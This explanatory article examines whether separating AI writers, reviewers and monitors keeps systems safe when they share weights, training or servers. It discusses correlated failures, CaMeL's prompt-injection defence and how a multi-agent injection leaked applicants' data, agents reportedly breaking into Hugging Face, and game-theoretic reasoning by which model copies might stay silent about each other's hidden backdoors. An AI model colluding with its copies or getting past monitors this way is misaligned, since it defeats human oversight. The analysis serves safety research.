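# Whether isolating AI components keeps a system safe when they share weights, training or infrastructure

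## What isolation promises and what AI components can share

In many AI systems, one component does a task, another reviews the result, and a third watches for misuse. Developers often keep these components apart so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. But the components may run the same model, learn from the same data or depend on the same servers. AI safety researchers disagree about how much safety the separation still provides in that case.

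For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both writes and reviews changes to software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the writer and reviewer as the same underlying model with different tasks. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day, as well as every one inside OpenAI. A Codex agent can run in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts its actions. Under the default settings described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), it can read files, edit those under one chosen folder and run local commands there, without network access. Suppose that the writer and reviewer each run in such a sandbox, that the reviewer sees the finished change, and that neither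 can send the other a message.

The writer and the reviewer can share weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Any number of machines can load the same weights. Each running session is an instance with its own context (the text it is processing), and instances that run the same weights are copies. In the simplest arrangement, the writer and the reviewer are copies that differ only in their instructions. A developer can also start from a base model, which has had a long first round of training on general text, and fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material) once for writing and once for reviewing. The two resulting models have different weights but come from the same base model.

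### Isolation and independence

Components are isolated when no path lets one send information to another or act on it. They are statistically independent when one component's failure does not make another's more likely. A system can have either property without the other.

Two copies in sealed sandboxes can be isolated and still fail together. Suppose training left the model with a habit of treating some unsafe way of storing passwords as normal. The writer produces the flaw, the reviewer reads the code with the same habit and passes it, and the flaw reaches users although no message ever crossed between the sandboxes. (The code under review is itself a path, and no review can do without it. In practice isolation means closing every path except those the task needs.)

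The reviewer could instead be a sanitiser, a conventional tool that runs a program and flags illegal uses of memory. It might sit on the same machine as the writer, which might even have permission to switch it off, so the two would not be isolated. But the security researcher Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, observes that such a tool does not share a language model's assumptions about how memory works. For the faults the sanitiser covers, there is no reason to expect its misses to coincide with the model's mistakes. This independence lasts only as long as the writer does not interfere with the sanitiser, since disabling it would make both fail at once.

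ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an international standard for vehicle electronics, draws much the same distinction. It separates cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's, from common-cause failures, in which a single event or root cause makes several elements fail directly. One of its examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and shuts down safely if they differ by 5 °C or more. The comparison catches drift in one sensor but not when both drift together. Similarly, two copies of a model checking each other's answers can miss an error they both make.

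The standard also has separate terms for the protection each design offers. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, a guide to the 2011 edition from the certification company exida, defines "freedom from interference" as the absence of cascading failures that lead to a breach of a safety goal. "Independence" also rules out common-cause failures that lead to such a breach. A sealed sandbox offers at best freedom from interference.

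### Three arguments that rest on separation

The redundancy argument holds that harm requires several components to fail at once, which should be rare. Take a reviewer that misses 5% of flaws, and add a second with the same miss rate. The probability that both miss a given flaw is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the reviewers' misses are independent, P(B given A) is still 0.05, and the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 flaws, one reviewer would miss 500 and the pair would miss 25. If the second reviewer misses exactly the flaws that the first one misses, P(B given A) is 1 and the pair misses 500, no better than one reviewer alone. If the second misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, the pair misses 250, ten times as many as if they were independent. Each reviewer catches 95% of flaws in all three cases, so testing them separately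 cannot show which case applies.

Adding more safeguards widens the gap between independent and correlated failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single safeguard. AI companies have adopted layered safeguards under the name "defence in depth". Dung and Mai find the approach among OpenAI's stated core principles and in Google DeepMind's plans against misuse. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert project chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring.

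Voting schemes also usually assume that faults are independent. Byzantine fault tolerance, a classical method for keeping a group of computers reliable when some misbehave, needs at least 3f + 1 machines to withstand f faults, so four machines can withstand one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several language models approve an action jointly, rejects the independence assumption. If all four voters come from one model family, a single weakness can corrupt every vote at once. The proposal therefore treats correlation as potentially high whenever voters share a model family, a prompt template or a source of retrieved documents, unless calibration data justify a lower figure. It seems right to require evidence for low correlation, since it is hard to tell from voters' individual scores whether they fail together.

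The non-collusion argument concerns coordination, not error. A writer that tried to slip a backdoor into a program would need the reviewer to keep quiet, and the two instances cannot agree to this if they cannot exchange messages. The argument assumes that the code carries no hidden signal. It also assumes that the instances would need to agree in order to collude, which is less obvious for copies, since each may respond to the same situation in the same way.

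Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI watch for a version of this problem by looking for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. They concede that no clean direct measurement exists, so they compare the reviewer's record on Codex's code with its record on code from people. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, against 53% for changes written by humans. The reviewer also recovered known bugs more consistently in human-written code. The team takes the overall record as a sign that oversight has not meaningfully weakened. The numbers are consistent with that reading, but also with a modest shared blind spot or a difference in the kinds of bug that people and models produce.

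The remaining argument for isolation is containment, meaning that a fault or a takeover in one component cannot reach the rest. The sandbox provides most of this containment, but a useful agent sometimes has to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox. A separate Codex agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled this reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request or do its damage without leaving the sandbox. Containment therefore depends partly on redundancy, because a malicious instruction that fools both the agent and its reviewer lets the agent act outside the sandbox.

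### What shapes the errors of two components

Ghanem uses "shared generative substrate" to mean everything upstream that shapes a component's errors. Two components can share more or less of it. Ghanem divides it into six dimensions and gives a way to test each.

The first thing AI components can share is the source of their training data. Models trained on overlapping text learn similar patterns of what normal code looks like, and a poisoned file in that text can affect all of them. Choosing another supplier may not help much, because Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, underlies much of the public training data for language models, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Companies could disclose how far their training sets overlap, or testers could plant harmless markers in public sources and see which models pick them up.

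Models share a lineage when they have common base weights or a common architecture, or when one has learned from another's outputs (distillation), and copies of a single model are the extreme case. Such models tend to make similar errors, and an input crafted to fool one often fools the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this risk as "model monoculture" and applies it to agents that share a base model, a training heritage or a prompt. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) holds that joint failure among agents with the same base model is no longer a conjecture, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence from deployed multi-agent systems limited. These claims are compatible, since an effect can be shown in a laboratory before anyone documents it in the field.

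The training procedure and vendor dimension includes alignment training, the further training that steers a model toward intended behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, sets out the values and priorities that the company wants in the Claude models it offers to the public. It also covers Claude instances that direct other Claude instances as subagents. A misjudgement in the document could therefore appear in both the directing instance and its subagents, and Anthropic gives the duplication of errors across conversations as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. Ghanem adds that models with common training may favour each other's work when judging it. One way to test for this is to hide who produced the work.

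Components can also share a toolchain, which consists of the software that turns a model into an agent, the agent's standing instructions, the documents it retrieves and the scanners it runs. If someone plants a malicious instruction in a document that both the writer and the reviewer consult, it reaches both, even if their weights differ.

Ghanem's last two dimensions concern the check more than the model. One is the method of verification. A trained model reviewing code can have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it, whereas a conventional analyser or a mathematical proof does not, within the class of faults it covers. The other is what the check compares the work against, which may be the model's own expectation, a written specification or the need the software is meant to meet. Suppose a specification omits the rule that only administrators may delete accounts. A model could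 follow it when writing the code, and a reviewing model from an unrelated company could follow it too and pass the code without that restriction.

Under this scheme, independence is a property of a pair of components, and Ghanem expresses the shortfall from it as a covariance. A reviewer may be independent of one writer and closely correlated with another. Even a human reviewer loses independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming a view. Buying the reviewer from a different company changes the training procedure and part of the lineage, but the training data remains largely the same. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that different organisational labels do not make models independent. However, Ghanem's central claim, that a writer, a defender and a tester drawn from one substrate fail together, is still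 a hypothesis, and the article reports no new experiment.

### What instances share while they run

Ghanem's dimensions explain correlated mistakes. Collusion and containment also depend on what passes between instances at run time and on how training rewarded them, so there is no single answer to whether two instances are "the same AI". Two models fine-tuned from one base have different weights but share their first round of training, so whether they count as the same depends on which of these is the test.

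Components can also share context. Suppose a developer has a model write a program and then adds a request to criticise it at the end of the same conversation. The critic starts from the same text as the writer and the same activations, the intermediate values that the model computed while processing that text, so it also has access to any signal in those values. Putting the critic's instructions at the very beginning changes how the model processes everything after them, so the critic and the writer no longer share activations, though they still share weights and most of the text. A shared memory, such as a searchable store of notes, lets information pass between instances whose contexts have nothing else in common, and a plan can develop there over many sessions.

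Training that scores two instances on their joint result favours strategies that they carry out together. For example, a reviewer rewarded whenever the writer's code was accepted would have little reason to object. Separate rewards remove this incentive to approve the code, even when the two instances are copies. Training can also give instances distinct roles, so that a model behaves differently depending on whether the context calls for writing or criticism. OpenAI does something like this with Codex, treating review as a separate training task.

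Shared servers and credentials can connect components even when their models have nothing in common. Two unrelated models may run on one machine or hold the same access key, and whoever takes control of one can use the key to act on the other's files. Shared infrastructure also gave OpenAI's agents a way to reach one another in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

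The table matches each dependency to the arguments it threatens most directly.

| Shared dependency | Argument under threat | How the argument can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Redundancy | Both components treat the same flaw as normal |
| Base model | Redundancy, non-collusion | Fine-tuned models keep common blind spots and may recognise the same signals |
| Weights | Redundancy, non-collusion | Copies respond alike without exchanging messages |
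| Alignment training | Redundancy, non-collusion | One misjudgement appears in every role, or joint rewards favour cooperation |
| Prompts and tools | Redundancy, containment | One planted instruction reaches every component |
| Specification | Redundancy | Every check passes work that meets a faulty requirement |
| Context or memory | Non-collusion, containment | A plan or a malicious text passes from one instance to the next |
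| Servers and credentials | Containment, non-collusion | A compromised component acts on the others or leaves them messages |

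## The case that separated components can be made safe

Shared weights, data and servers can make components fail together, but a developer can design a system so that many of these failures do little harm. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued for such designs in 2022. He was answering the common objection that having AI systems check one another adds no safety, because sufficiently capable systems will always collude against the people who run them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had said in 2015 that nobody had spelled out the assumptions behind this objection, and Drexler found that this was still true seven years later.

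### Drexler's argument against inevitable collusion

Drexler considers systems that answer questions at a superhuman level. He assumes that developers control what information each system receives in training and in use, but he allows that each might give deceptive answers and support the others' deceptions.

Collusion is easiest among a few similar parties who talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that the others are in the same position. It is also easier if the plan can survive a few defections. Drexler argues that AI developers can reverse each of these conditions, mostly through practices they have other reasons to adopt.

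| Condition that impedes collusion | Practice that helps to create it |
|---|---|
| Many parties | Several systems propose competing answers |
| A single defector can spoil the plan | Several critics examine each answer, and any of them can expose a deception |
| Different histories and objectives | Proposers and critics pursue opposed goals |
| Few routes for communication | Each component connects only to those its task requires |
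| One-off decisions, with little view of what others do | A fixed model handles each problem without memory of earlier ones |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Each system learns what its task requires and little about the wider arrangement |

The conditions reinforce one another. For example, adding critics helps only if they differ, because ten copies that always make the same decision catch no more deceptions than one.

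Drexler presents this as an existence argument. The objection is that every possible group of capable systems would collude, so a single group that does not collude would refute it. Showing that one design fails does not prove the objection, because other designs may work. Drexler had no superintelligent systems to test, and he gave reasons to expect that a safe group can be built but did not prove it. One critic replied that developers must still choose between approaches, so they need to know how likely collusion is as well as whether they can avoid it, and Drexler agreed. His argument justifies trying such designs, but anyone who claims that a particular system is safe needs evidence about that system.

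He also concedes that copies given the same input will give the same answer, deceptive or not, so for some purposes a designer must count them as one source of information. But many roles, such as proposer and critic, designer and tester, or actor and auditor, call for systems that are not copies. OpenAI's use of one underlying model to write and review code therefore differs from the arrangement he recommends.

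Some constraints work even when the components are copies of the same model. Copies cannot coordinate on anything that requires new information if they have no communication channel, and they cannot synchronize their actions without a shared clock. An auditor can also restart a saved copy many times and vary its situation, which makes some deceptions risky. Some researchers doubt that these measures are enough, because copies may cooperate by reasoning alike.

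### Separation in security engineering

Security engineers have long built systems out of people and programs they could not fully trust. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among their design principles. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs only one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

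An AI system could apply the two-key principle by requiring two approvals for a payment. However, if both approvals come from copies of the same model, one misleading invoice may lead both to approve the payment.

Software verification has its own version of the principle in IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that defines independent verification as technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorsed the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, for safety systems in US nuclear plants. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers systems and hardware as well as software.

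*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, an early-1990s National Academies review of the Space Shuttle's software, explains what the three properties require. Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they work in a separate organisation that chooses what to test, how and when. Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget, so nobody can weaken a check by diverting its money.

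The review also grades actual arrangements by how independent the verifiers are. In the "classical" form, they have all three kinds of independence, as in the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote software and another verified it. In the "internal" form, a single company does both under different managers. According to the review, their common culture leaves the verifiers prone to the same omissions as the developers. An "embedded" team reports to the same managers as the developers and barely counts as independent. On this scale, a reviewing model from the same company as the writing model would rank as internal at best, even in a perfectly sealed sandbox.

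Ghanem argues that even the classical form no longer guarantees what it was meant to, because two organisations can be separate in all three respects and still license the same model. They would then meet the standard but share the model's blind spots. The Shuttle review contains a rule that could help. Verifiers should have their own tools, and where they must share one with the developers, they should run extra tests to check that it does not hide errors. If a shared model counts as a shared tool, a developer who wants to claim independent review would first have to test whether the reviewer misses the writer's mistakes unusually often.

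### Why fixed weights are not a channel

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users depend on, because any of them, especially a shared variable, could carry information between users. Copies of a model all depend on the same weights, so the weights might look like a path for information too.

They are not, as long as they stay fixed. A channel exists when something the sender does changes what the receiver gets. An instance reads the weights without altering them, so a second instance loads the same numbers whatever the first has done. If W is the weights, x the second instance's input and y its output, and a is anything the first instance does, then without another path between them

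P(y given W, x, a) = P(y given W, x).

Suppose one copy of a model finds a password in its sandbox. The other copy cannot learn the password from the weights, because they were finished before the first copy found it. But both copies might pick the same number when asked to choose one, or overlook the same bug, because the weights influence both. In statistical terms, the weights are a common cause, so they make the copies' behaviour correlated without carrying any message between them.

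Training could leave every copy of a model with a rule such as "approve any code that contains a certain odd comment", and each copy would still have the rule in its own sandbox. But the copy writing the code would have to include the comment, and a filter that removed comments would keep the reviewing copy from seeing it. Closing channels is therefore useful even when copies share weights. This argument fails if the developer later trains the model on its copies' outputs, because what one copy writes can then affect later ones.

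Closing channels between components does not address their shared blind spots, though. A designer must either find components that fail differently or build a system that is safe even if they fail in the same way.

### A design that does not need independent models

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes the latter approach. It protects an AI agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material the agent reads. Ordinary code limits what that material can affect, so the defence does not rely on a model noticing the attack.

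CaMeL builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which gives two language models separate roles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL implements it. A privileged model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, the reader, extracts information from untrusted material but has no access to tools. A conventional software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and can check these labels against a security policy before each tool call.

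Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at three. The planner writes three steps: fetch the messages, have the reader extract Bob's address, and send the note to that address. An attacker has posted a message in the channel telling the agent to forward everyone's files.

The planner never sees that message. The reader does, and may obey it completely, but it has no tool for forwarding files and can only return a value for the address. The attacker's remaining option is to have the reader return a false address. The labels show that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy against such recipients would stop the note. (It would also stop an honest note to Bob, unless someone confirmed his address or the policy made an exception.)

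In CaMeL, it does not matter if the planner and reader are copies and the attacker's message would fool either of them. The message reaches only the reader, and the design already allows for the attacker controlling the reader. For two reviewers voting on the message, being copies would be the worst case, because both would fail whenever one did. The argument for CaMeL does not multiply one model's failure rate by the other's, so it does not require their failures to be independent.

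Later work has formalized this reasoning. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, describes a small programming language for agents and proves noninterference, which means that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that passes a test for being trusted.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if the twin has every leak that the agent has. For example, an agent might look up a user's account number and then summarise an email. If it can also fetch web pages, an instruction in the email could make it request a web address containing the account number. Dongol proved that a monitor prevents such leaks, whatever the plan, if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently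 withdraws every tool an injection could call. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, the agent can still leak data before then.

In Dongol's proof, the attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when, so the proof covers any blind spot, including one shared by every model in the system. The theorem holds only if each injection triggers a single call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

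### How well CaMeL works in practice

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a lead agent delegates work to others. It adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks, and ran 949 attacked cases for each of five models under each set-up. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran its own CaMeL, and never when CaMeL was extended to cover messages between agents.

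Older models account for most of the improvement. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and then to zero, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods broke every leading model in a large public test. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore rests more on CaMeL's guarantee than on this benchmark.

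Protection makes the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, where the same model served as both planner and reader in every run, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extended version lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the planner must write its whole program before seeing any data. If an email shows that the job needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

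*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports a larger loss of usefulness. In its adapted run of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw's own defence, the agent completed 59, though a few attacks succeeded. The comparison required changes to CaMeL's released code, so a well-tuned version might complete more than 29.

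Nikolaou and colleagues try to avoid some wasted work by checking the program before it runs. Their tool maps the steps the program could take and checks them against rules that span the whole task, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If a possible path breaks a rule, the tool sends that path back to the planner to guide a new attempt. Because the map simplifies loops, the tool may reject some safe programs.

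### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL controls where information goes but cannot verify whether it is true. An attacker who cannot add a step to the program may still falsify a summary the user relies on, or change which planned branch the program takes.

The problem is worse for agents that work by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, extends the design to such agents and adds model-based checks of what is on the screen. These checks struggled to block fake cookie notices without also blocking legitimate pages. An attack that manipulated pixels got past both a check of the screenshot and one that also used the page's underlying structure. The defence here depends on models detecting deception, so their shared weaknesses matter again.

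Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database, another sent messages and a third directed them. Each agent ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 in both of CaMeL's model roles. The database contained a malicious instruction. The directing agent's planner never received it, but the planner's program copied the database text into a request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then emailed job applicants' details to an outside address.

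The team proved that any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source can fail in this way if the agents can pass tool results into requests to one another. Their extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

The user's own request can also carry an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of someone who unknowingly copies malicious text from a website into a prompt. CaMeL treats the request as trusted, so its planner will read the malicious text.

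The planner is a more serious gap for anyone worried about misaligned AI. If training gave it a harmful aim, it could write a harmful program without an attacker's help. A policy might block some of the program's tool calls, but only those its author thought to forbid. CaMeL still depends on a trustworthy planner, even though it doesn't require the two models to fail independently.

### What this view has to assume

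The argument assumes that the designer has found and closed the channels. Dongol lists conditions that a real system must meet for the theorems to apply. Every tool call and every untrusted read must go through the monitor, and a new session must erase everything the model retained from untrusted content. Even a refusal can convey information if the attacker can see it. An agent fails these conditions if its memory carries over between sessions or if it has a browser that the monitor does not control.

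If designers claim that a system is redundant, its components must differ in ways that matter for the failure in question. *Schneider on Security* makes this point about replicated computers. Physically separate machines with narrow connections tend to break down independently, but an attack that compromises one would probably work on the others. Separation can therefore justify a claim about accidents without justifying one about attacks. Using models from different makers might help with both, but how much would have to be measured.

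The code at the boundary must also be correct. Even a mathematical proof does not fully guarantee this. Ghanem notes that the correctness proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use seldom reveals an unwanted path through them.

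CaMeL's interpreter could let an email affect a result without marking that result as untrusted. Suppose a program sets the recipient to Alice and changes it to Bob only if an email contains a request to do so. If the email contains no such request, the recipient remains Alice and may keep its "trusted" label, even though the email determined the result. Garby, Gordon and Sands identified this kind of error in CaMeL's tracking. Peters-Gill and colleagues built their extended version on the same interpreter and acknowledge that it inherits the flaw, so the software may fail to enforce the separation that their security argument assumes.

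## The case that a shared origin defeats separation

CaMeL stays safe even when one message would fool both of its models, but most systems that divide work between components cannot do this. They rely on one component to catch another's mistakes, and critics of separation doubt that this works when the components share an origin.

Proponents argue that components made in the same way tend to overlook the same things, whether or not any of them has a harmful aim. They also argue that copies that reason alike may decide to act together without communicating. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, reviewers with different blind spots would catch more mistakes, but they would add no protection if they all preferred to keep quiet about what they found.

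### Why components made alike miss the same things

Two components can fail together even if they share only the problems they face. Ghanem takes this point from the software-reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose that half of all programming tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, the writer introduces a certain kind of flaw 2% of the time, and the reviewer would miss it 2% of the time. On a hard task, both figures are 18%. Each component fails 10% of the time on average, so if their failures were independent, a flaw would get past the pair in 1% of tasks. The true figure is 1.64%, the average of 0.02 × 0.02 and 0.18 × 0.18, because both components do badly on the hard tasks.

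A shared origin can greatly widen this gap. If training has taught a model to treat a flawed pattern as normal, the model is more likely to write that pattern and less likely to flag it in review. In the extreme case, the writer and the reviewer fail on exactly the same 10% of tasks. Each still has a 10% failure rate, but flaws now get through in 10% of tasks.

Code review by colleagues is useful even though human programmers also learn from the same textbooks and copy the same idioms, which may seem to count against this argument. Ghanem accepts that people share blind spots, but replies that what matters is how far the writer's blind spots overlap with the reviewer's. A person and a model learned in different ways from different material, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two copies. As evidence, Ghanem cites work in which altered inputs that reliably fool classifiers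 affected human observers much less strongly, and only under severe time pressure. That is suggestive, but the task was quite different from code review.

### How far alignment techniques share weaknesses

The same problem could affect the techniques that developers use to make a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly.
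- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another model supply the ratings, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outdo its supervisor.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alters it.
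- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined result.

Dung and Mai checked each technique against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give the technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They reasoned from each technique's design and from published findings, and ran no experiments. For example, they judged that collusion between AI systems threatens RLAIF, because the model in training could collude with the model that rates it, but not RLHF, where people give all the ratings.

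| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to check | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
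| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique has the failure mode. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code. Dangerous generalisation means a model behaves well in alignment training but badly in new situations.

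RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap the most, with the same six failure modes, and RLHF has five of those six. Dung and Mai say this is because all three adjust a model that has already gone through general pretraining. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no failure mode in common. Some entries are less certain than they look, because Dung and Mai say in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion after all, and they treat capability gains as a failure mode of Scientist AI.

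Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but vary enough to make some combinations attractive. Debate and representation engineering would cover every failure mode except dangerous generalisation if the two could work together, but nobody has shown that they can. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for them.

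They also advise researchers to favour techniques that fail differently from existing ones, even if those techniques are less reliable alone. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, would leave a joint failure rate of 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, would reduce the joint rate to 2%.

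The table shows shared failure modes, not measured correlations, so it cannot supply such numbers. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to early deception, yet one might correct a deceptive model that the other leaves unchanged. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, where separation between components matters most. Their analysis still bears indirectly on separation, because if RLHF fails to remove a deceptive tendency from a base model, a writer and a reviewer fine-tuned from that model may both keep it, however well a developer isolates them.

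### The choice facing two copies

A reviewer that notices a backdoor must decide whether to report it. Imagine two copies of a model that cannot communicate. Each has hidden a backdoor in its own code and found the one in the other's. Each can stay silent or report its twin, and receives the following payoff:

| | Twin stays silent | Twin reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 4 | 1 |

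This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model in game theory of a failure to cooperate. Whatever its twin does, a copy earns one point more by reporting than by staying silent. If both copies follow this reasoning, both report, which is what a developer who relies on mutual review hopes for. Each then gets 1 point, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent.

But a copy might reason that its twin, being the same model in the same position, will probably choose as it does. If p is the probability that the twin makes the same choice, the expected payoffs are

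silence: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

reporting: 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p.

Silence is better when 3p is greater than 4 − 3p, that is, when p is above 2/3. A copy that puts the chance of a match at 90% expects 2.7 from silence and 1.3 from reporting. The copy is following evidential decision theory, because it treats its choice as evidence about things the choice does not affect.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They hold that an agent should choose based on what its choice would cause, and because the copies are isolated, neither can cause the other's silence. Let q be the probability that the twin stays silent. The copy's own choice doesn't change q, so silence is worth 3q and reporting is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Reporting is worth one point more for every value of q. Joyce (2016) states the premise in *Causal decision theory*: "What you do won't affect what Twin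 does."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses the same dilemma with two people who think alike, and calls cooperation there "auspicious but not efficacious". One person's cooperation is a good sign that the other will cooperate, but doesn't cause them to. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads on the first toss, a second head becomes more likely, but turning the coin from tails to heads by hand after the first toss would not have that effect.

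Philosophers have long had this dispute. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, observed that the twins face a version of Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a person can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. Critics of causal decision theory, which recommends taking both, object that people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Its defenders reply that the puzzle rewards irrational behaviour. They can also grant that, before the prediction is made, it would be rational to develop a disposition to take one box.

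An AI system's dispositions come largely from training, so copies might stay silent even if causal decision theory is correct. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine models cooperated fully once told that the other player was 60–80% similar to them, while one defected at every level of similarity. The paper also cites an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

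### When a twin's likely choice is a reason for silence

The threshold of 2/3 assumes that the twin is equally likely to match the copy whichever option the copy chooses. More generally, let a be the chance that the twin stays silent if the copy does, and c the chance that the twin reports if the copy does. Silence is then worth 3a and reporting is worth 4 − 3c, so silence is better only if a + c is above 4/3.

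Two copies can match often without meeting this condition. Suppose that both stay silent 90% of the time, choosing at random and independently, and that both know this. They make the same choice 82% of the time, well above 2/3. But a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, which add up to 1, so even an evidential reasoner should report. Its own choice gives it no new information about the twin. If a copy were unsure how its model tends to behave, its choice would be evidence about the tendency that both copies share.

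The threshold can also be lower than 2/3. If a twin that does not follow the copy's reasoning always reports, c is 1 and silence is better once a exceeds 1/3. Kundu and colleagues read examples of the models' reasoning and found that models treating similarity as a probability of matching most often made this assumption. A few instead assumed that a dissimilar player would do the opposite of what they did, which gives a threshold of 2/3.

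A developer could try to discourage silence by increasing the reward for a lone reporter. Raising that payoff from 4 to 10 lifts the original threshold from 2/3 to 5/6. But a copy that is certain its twin will match never expects to be the only one reporting, so even a very large reward would not change its choice. The developer would have to give joint reporting a higher payoff than joint silence. This weakens one of Drexler's safeguards, the threat of a single defector, when the possible defectors are copies that reason this way.

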